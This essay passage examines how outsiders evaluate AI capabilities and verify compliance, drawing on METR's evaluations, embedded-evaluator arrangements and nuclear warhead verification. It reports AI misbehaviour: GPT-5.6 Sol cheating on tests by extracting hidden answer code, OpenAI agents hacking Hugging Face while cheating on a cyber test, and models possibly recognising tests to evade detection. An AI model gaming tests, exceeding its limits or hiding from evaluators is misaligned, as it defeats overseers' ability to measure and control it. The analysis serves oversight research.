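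*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

At 95% confidence, then, the model might still succeed in up to about one attempt in ten. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. They can rarely run that many attempts at a task that takes hours.

The limit also applies only to that task, with the instructions, tools and amount of effort used in the test. If the testers forgot to install a program that the model needed, all 30 failures had the same cause, and another 3,000 would give no further evidence that the model lacks the capability.

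Failure at an easy task can be much better evidence that a capability is missing than failure at a hard one. A model that cannot find a known flaw in a short program, even with generous help, is unlikely to find unknown flaws in an operating system. But as models improve, they pass the easy tests, and testers must rely on failures at hard tasks. Testers can run fewer attempts at those tasks and know less about what a good attempt looks like.

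### Abilities that appear after the test

A model can also become more capable after the test. If the developer continues to train it, its weights change and it is no longer quite the model that was tested. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train it too, using examples of the task it failed.

Better tools can make a model more capable without further training. Users can connect it to software that lets it run programs, search documents, keep notes and check its own work. A task the model failed in testing may be manageable a year later with better software.

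Users can also apply more computing power to each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is when guessing a password. Someone with 50 laboratory recipes may have to try them all to find one that works.

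Testers can allow for such gains by leaving a safety margin. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, concluded from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create certain serious risks. When it later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that model to be one such small improvement. The approach is reasonable, but it uses a test result as a forecast, which a large or unexpected improvement could prove wrong.

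### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. METR expresses ability in software work as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

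| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for measuring how much assigned work the model will do properly. It is less suitable for showing that an ability is missing, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting shortcut attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

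The task lengths are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

Even the lowest figure is about four times METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that a safety margin can shrink quickly.

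METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which did not suggest that the model was far ahead of its rivals. This was probably the best judgement available, but it used figures from the company METR was evaluating and assumed that the model had not jumped well above the trend. OpenAI could also legally block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

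### When a model recognises a test

A model may perform differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 60% chance that testers would bring out the ability if it exists. A test that doesn't find the ability lowers the government's estimate to 29%. If the model's recognising the test reduces the testers' chance to 30%, the estimate falls only to 41%. Repeating the test may not help, because the model may recognise it every time. If testers do bring out the ability, that is still good evidence that it exists.

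A similar problem affects reports of good behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

American analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq when they took a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Such reasoning is safe only if some possible finding would count in the suspect's favour. To get such a finding, according to METR, outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test shortly before release does not provide.

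### "Cannot rule out" and "not crossed"

Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level on its scale of cyber capability. OpenAI placed Astra at that level the following month. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

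These two wordings reflect different ways of handling doubt. A company that takes precautions until it can show that a capability is missing will often have to say "cannot rule out". Given the same results, a company that waits for evidence that the capability is present could say "not crossed". To interpret either statement, an outsider needs to know what result would have led the company to say the opposite.

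Outside review of Anthropic's judgements about weapons has barely begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That report predates the release of Opus 5.5, so a favourable review would support Anthropic's general approach but not directly confirm the finding about that model. SecureBio also needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

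Researchers can also test whether a model helps people do something they could not do alone. A randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, published in February 2026, found no significant difference between those who had AI help and those who did not, but this does not prove that AI had no effect.

A hypothetical result for a trial of that size shows why. If the novices were split evenly between the two groups and 10% of each group succeeded, the measured effect would be zero. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 percentage points below zero to 10 above, so AI might still have nearly doubled the success rate. Researchers would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

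Even a very large trial would provide little evidence about people with more training than its participants. It also would not cover later models, and a trial published in February 2026 had to use models available some time earlier.

### From the public interface to a desk inside

Closer access makes it less likely that testers will miss an ability, though each level still leaves something out.

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they may still miss |
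|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get the model to do | Abilities that safeguards block |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Abilities that need further training or better tools |
| Weights and training records | How the model responds to further training, and how it developed | Other models, and how staff use them |
| Employee-level presence | Unreleased models, internal incidents and what staff know | Anything the company withholds or the evaluators have no time to read |

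Testers who use the public interface may mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI therefore gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to its raw step-by-step reasoning. Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of cyber tests.

Testers who had the weights could train the model on a task it had failed, which is the most direct way to find out whether it is close to having the ability. But every extra copy of the weights is another one that could be stolen, so developers would need a way to let outsiders test a model without exposing it to theft.

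All these checks can come too late if outsiders see only the finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and has an interest in the paper's proposal to place evaluators inside companies. But the paper is right about timing, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

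Even evaluators who work on site at a company may not be able to examine everything. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had considerably worse judgement than human researchers.

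### What METR saw at Anthropic

Deeper access can give evaluators more evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff to investigate how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. *The Indian Express*' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes scores from unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested.

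Interviews alone would have been confusing. Staff who used the most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. The rate of improvement rose much less, which suggests that they overestimated the effect or that the work AI speeds up most is not what limits research.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its August report, the company said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may have been correct, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

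In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's access let it show that the case was borderline, but did not remove the uncertainty.

The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

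Managed access works best when the host's secrets are unrelated to what the inspectors need to find out. At Anthropic, the secrets were what METR needed to find out, because whatever was speeding up the company's research was both a risk and a commercial advantage. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off especially severe. METR could still publish its conclusions and describe the redactions, so readers who trust METR learned a good deal, but a rival government that did not trust it would have little evidence to rely on.

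### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty could do careful work despite these ties, but a critical finding might cost Accenture other business with Anthropic, beyond the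 evaluation fee.

METR's terms, announced on 15 October, are stronger. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. McCandlish says METR's November report came from a separate arrangement that began before the September pledge.

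On 22 September, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. These included time to fix problems before a report is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay can be justified if the report would help hackers exploit a flaw, but it also gives the company time to shape how the public hears about the flaw.

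### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers called the reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they warned the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues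 from speaking.

The published statements don't show who is right. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be more careful with outsiders. OpenAI may have had to enforce its rules, but evaluators who rely on employees for information will probably learn less, at least until the company clarifies what staff may share.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their terms differ a great deal from those at Anthropic, and from one another.

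| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto on findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow review; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Paid by Anthropic; early stage |
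| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; limited list of employees to interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

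Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and pays for computing. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which other outsiders cannot test for themselves, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

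Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something to report from coming forward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

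Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Von Arx has the stronger argument if the standard is "employee-like access", but the programme is a first attempt and still gives outsiders much more access than the public interface does.

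The subject matter of the four OpenAI assessments is a bigger limitation for someone who wants to know whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. They mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, not what the models could do to help someone build a weapon. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Because that claim is about past conduct, good internal records could help Apollo check it, much as the enrichment plant's logbooks helped inspectors in South Africa.

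### What governments can demand

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors, however, work for an authority with a legal right to be there, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed in September provides for outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

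The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers closer to those of a bank regulator. The Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It is less clear how far they apply to models that an American company uses only internally, where METR found the strongest evidence of acceleration. Even with full access, a model's failure on a test would not prove that it lacks the ability.

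California relies more on disclosure. Since January 2026 its law has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, but it does not give state officials a general right to enter a laboratory and test a model.

In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a court will mostly want evidence about the incidents in dispute, so the case may establish a lot about what OpenAI's models did in 2026 without showing what they cannot do.

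## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

METR could assess Anthropic's research only by seeing the secrets behind it. Governments that want to verify that nuclear warheads have been scrapped have a similar problem. Inspectors must confirm that the object is a real warhead, because the host country could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. But a measurement detailed enough to recognise a warhead could also help someone to build one. Past treaties avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers instead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to confirm to another that it has dismantled nuclear weapons.

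Physicists have spent decades designing instruments that would show an inspector whether a warhead is genuine without revealing anything else about it. Some researchers now hope to check AI developers in a similar way.

### A green light or a red one

Most designs use an information barrier. A detector measures radiation from the object, a computer analyses the readings, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

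In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two ways to program the computer. It can check for agreed attributes, such as plutonium above a minimum mass. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked together on this approach from 1996 to 2002. Its weakness is that the host knows the thresholds and therefore exactly which fakes would pass. The computer can instead compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that inspectors already accept as real. A fake then has to match a whole pattern instead of a few numbers.

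With either method, both sides have to trust the device. The host needs to know that it does not store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector needs to know that the green light depends on them. Building the device together is not enough, because it will probably stay with the host between inspections, and the host could tamper with it.

Opening the box does not help much either. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a modern circuit can have millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray images to show. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are larger and simpler, but both sides would still have to check the software.

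### Neutrons instead of marbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an instrument that never records the secret, so that nobody has to guard it. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

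For example, suppose a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host and inspector first agree on a total of 1,000. Each cup holds 300, so the host privately puts 700 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 1,000, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not that they held 300.

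If one cup held only 200, the host could put 800 marbles in one of the buckets to compensate. But the trick works only if the inspector empties the short cup into that bucket, which will happen half the time. If they repeat the test ten times with freshly filled buckets, the host's chance of avoiding detection every time is (1/2)^10, or just under 0.1%.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. In the version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in *Nature* in 2014, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the inside. The inspection hides that image as follows:

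1. The two sides agree on a number *N*, the count each detector would reach if nothing stood in the beam.
2. In private, the host exposes each detector to some neutrons in advance. If a real warhead would let *x* neutrons register at that position, the host preloads *N* − *x*.
3. The host presents one preloaded set of detectors for a reference warhead and another for the item under test. The inspector chooses which set goes with which object.
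4. The beam passes through each object, and the new neutrons add to the preload.
5. The inspector reads the detectors. Behind a genuine warhead, every one should show about (*N* − *x*) + *x* = *N*.

A genuine item gives a flat reading of *N*, as if there had been no object. If a dummy lets through *y* neutrons instead of the genuine item's *x*, the detector shows *N* − *x* + *y*, and the inspector sees the difference. That difference may also reveal something about the real design, so a host who cheats risks exposing its own secrets.

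The random errors must also be uninformative. Neutron counts vary randomly around their average, and the variation grows with the count. If the host could preload exactly *N* − *x*, only the second exposure would add variation, and an inspector who saw many results could work out *x* from how much they varied. Because the host also preloads with neutrons, both exposures add variation, and the total varies just as a count of *N* would.

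Real detectors also make the odds a little worse than one half. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that a cheating host escapes one round with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of objects, including the reference warhead, and β is the chance that a fake passes by luck with the wrong preload. With two objects and a β of 10%, the host has a 55% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 0.25% chance of escaping it in ten independent rounds. With ten objects and the same β, the chance falls to 19% for one round and about 0.13% for four.

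### From metal cubes to uranium

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at Princeton. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contained no electronics that either side could rig. The team used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads.

When the test object matched the reference, the seven detectors each recorded about 1,200 bubbles, with differences within the expected error. The team then tried four altered arrangements and detected three of them beyond reasonable doubt. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. Readings that uneven would arise by chance 1.3% of the time, so an inspector who tolerated false alarms in 5% of tests would have rejected the object, but one who tolerated only 1% would have accepted it. Longer exposures should make the test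 more sensitive. The team used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues on a panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out a more basic difficulty, which is that the method shows only that objects are alike. The host could present a set of identical empty containers. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead that they already believe is real, perhaps taken from a missile on duty, and they have to keep track of it from then on, because the proof is only as reliable as this continuity of knowledge.

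The panel also worried about honest mistakes. If the object stood slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges would show up in the result. If the neutron source failed to fire, the inspector would see the bare preload and could work out the entire image. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many tests. Each measurement might also take tens of minutes to hours, so the parties could not repeat it hundreds of times, as computers do in cryptography.

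*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests a remedy for accidental leaks. Someone photographs the detectors without developing the film. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing secret. The inspector can compare them with the photographs to check that the host has not altered them. A host could still refuse to release an embarrassing result and blame a leak, though repeated refusals would look suspicious.

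Another problem is that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the people who take part in it, since anyone else could suspect the host and the inspector of staging it. Marleau and colleagues note that in arms control, other governments may also want to be convinced.

In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier that people can check by hand. It has about 500 ordinary electrical components, each around a centimetre across, and no chips or software. Neutrons of different energies reach the detector at different times, and each isotope absorbs particular energies. The device counts neutrons in only two short time windows, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies it does not, and the inspector sees only those two counts. The raw signal, which could reveal more, passes through only 15 of the components. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the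 beam further disguises the object.

The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for a highly enriched uranium plate and 0.482 for a depleted uranium plate presented as one. The difference is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the two plates were at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the result uses data from only the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. The team has not yet tested plutonium, realistic shapes or fakes with the wrong geometry. Someone could also replace a component before delivery, and the team has left the rules for checking parts to later work. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have published a related zero-knowledge scheme.

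### Records that a company cannot rewrite

Data are easier to compare than warheads because two copies of a file can be identical. A program can also reduce any file to a short string called a hash. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. If a company gives inspectors the hash of a model, it makes what cryptographers call a commitment, because it cannot later pass off a different model as the original.

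In Cankaya's plan for monitoring data centres, network taps would send the verifier only signed hashes of the traffic. The verifier would pick some hashes to check, and the operator would have to load the matching data into an isolated room of computers. The hashes would prove that this data had passed through the cables. The computers could then check whether the work was allowed, and would release only an agreed answer.

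Chips can also sign records of their own activity, one of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Cankaya does not think rival states should depend on these records, because nobody can prove that an advanced chip has no hidden flaw, and a government might put pressure on the manufacturer. His plan relies on guards and inspectors to make sure that the taps are genuine and properly connected. His target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

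Nobody has shown such a system working across a large data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm in the field, describes a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing similar mechanisms on racks of older H100s. A government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. Both projects use far fewer chips than the 29,000 in the example of a forbidden run.

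Larger systems would also produce more unexplained errors. Cankaya expects a verifier to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one check in a million failed because of a software bug or a cosmic ray, the verifier would raise a few false alarms every day, and the two governments would need an agreed way to tell them from cheating.

### Sealed computers

Confidential computing has come much further commercially, and recent NVIDIA chips include it. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This can prove that agreed code processed someone's private data and produced a particular result.

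Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to demonstrate how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on data that each kept private. He believes companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. That is plausible for the computing, since the hardware is already on sale, but the demonstration did not test a national inspection system.

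The same arrangement would let outsiders test a model they cannot copy. The developer would supply the model, the tester would supply the questions, and neither would see what the other supplied. The questions need to be hidden because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

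A sealed test would prove how a particular model scored on a particular set of questions but, for the same reasons as an open test, could not prove that the model lacks an ability. It might even be worse than an open test at finding one, because good testers change their approach when they see something odd, and in a sealed test they could run only code the developer had already approved.

The tested model also has to be the one that people use. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally lacked enough information to verify this. A hash of the tested model would help only if trusted hardware confirmed that the same model was answering customers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for commercial models and lists what outsiders would still learn, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, which commercial services already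 disclose when they report usage.

### Proving how a model was trained

An inspector may want to know whether a developer's model came from the declared training run. The developer could save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between, and give the inspector hashes of both. The inspector would pick some intervals and repeat the training to see whether the saved copy at the start of each leads to the one at the end.

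Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 30 of them, which takes about 3% of the original computation. The inspector has a 96% chance of catching at least one falsified interval if the developer falsified 100, but only a 3% chance if the developer falsified just one, perhaps to include forbidden data.

The repeat must run on computers that both sides trust, and those may not behave exactly like the originals. Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can yet meet the conditions behind their 5.9% limit on hidden work. They estimate that the limit could rise to about 34% if the verifier's chips differed slightly from the operator's in energy use. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is an unsolved problem.

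In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted computers. The developer would prove that the stated code and data produced the stated model without revealing any of them. But Marleau and colleagues noted that proving a simple claim about a single hash could take hours or days, and training a large model involves vastly more computation. Methods have improved since then, but Cankaya still treats these proofs as a fallback until they mature. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that, for some kinds of computation, researchers have already found limits on how much faster a check can be than the computation itself, even when privacy isn't needed.

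A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Harack suggests that developers could show that their training data contain no dangerous knowledge, but they would first need a definition of dangerous knowledge that a computer can apply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that even whether a given text is in the training data can be ambiguous, and that developers could evade a rule that checks for matching strings of words. A developer might then train on a paraphrase of a dangerous text and still truthfully prove that it had followed the rule.

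Describing what is being proved can reveal a secret. The proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) hide the system under inspection, but the specification is public. If the specification is so detailed that only one system could meet it, a reader could use it to reconstruct the system.

### Harmless answers and what they add up to

Harack's central argument is that inspection by software can reveal less than inspection by people. Human inspectors remember what they see in a laboratory or a weapons store, but both sides can read a program down to the last byte and confirm that it releases only the agreed result. If he is right, the trade-off between assurance and exposure becomes much less severe, and states could accept checks they would refuse from human inspectors.

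Daley accepts that a good zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but worries that a rival could infer secrets by combining those messages with other information. A series of routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, it might show when a new model is due. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Improvements that help to detect a forbidden run would therefore also help to extract secrets. A government that expects this will offer less data, and its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access.

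Even the timing of compliance reports can reveal secrets. If a laboratory had to issue a signed statement after every large training run, a rival could learn from the dates when each run ended. Issuing one statement every three months to cover all runs would hide those dates, but a forbidden run of 100 days could be almost over before anyone heard of it. Daley argues that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model.

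*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems questioning one another, finds that accurate transcripts can gradually reveal a good deal about something one side wants to hide. Shorter or less precise transcripts might reveal less, but could also make the oversight less accurate.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, which means that evidence of compliance can be separated from all other information and that the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. He does not think this work shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state, and he calls it conjecture whether the monitoring of advanced AI chips ever could.

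Harack and Daley disagree less than they seem to. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre guarded by both sides, with commitments to ensure that each side brought the right data. His case is strongest for companies and regulators, because a regulator is unlikely to compare a developer's answers with intercepted messages and spy satellite photographs. Daley's warning carries more weight between rival states.

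But Daley's argument applies much more to detailed logs than to a single yes or no on a fixed date. An answer that everyone expected reveals very little, however good the analysis. Irregular timing, extra detail and failed tests are greater risks to the host, but designers can at least reduce them.

### What the host leaves out

Cryptography cannot reveal something that the host never presents. A state could dismantle 1,000 genuine warheads under a perfect zero-knowledge protocol and keep 50 more in a tunnel. Glaser and Goldston list the search for covert warheads as very important but set it aside. Inspectors will not receive signed records from a chip they do not know about, and a developer can submit one model for sealed tests while withholding a more capable one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research and groups the methods for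 finding covert projects separately from those for declared chips.

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) considers how to prove where an object is without revealing its exact position. Such a proof could show that a chip is in an American data centre, or that a given nuclear weapon is not in Antarctica, where a treaty forbids them. But a state could prove this for every weapon on its list and still have an unlisted one there.

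A good test of authenticity would stop a state from handing over dummies in place of warheads it had hidden. Inspectors would still need production records, witnesses or intelligence to find the hidden warheads, and these are much harder to reduce to a pass-or-fail result.
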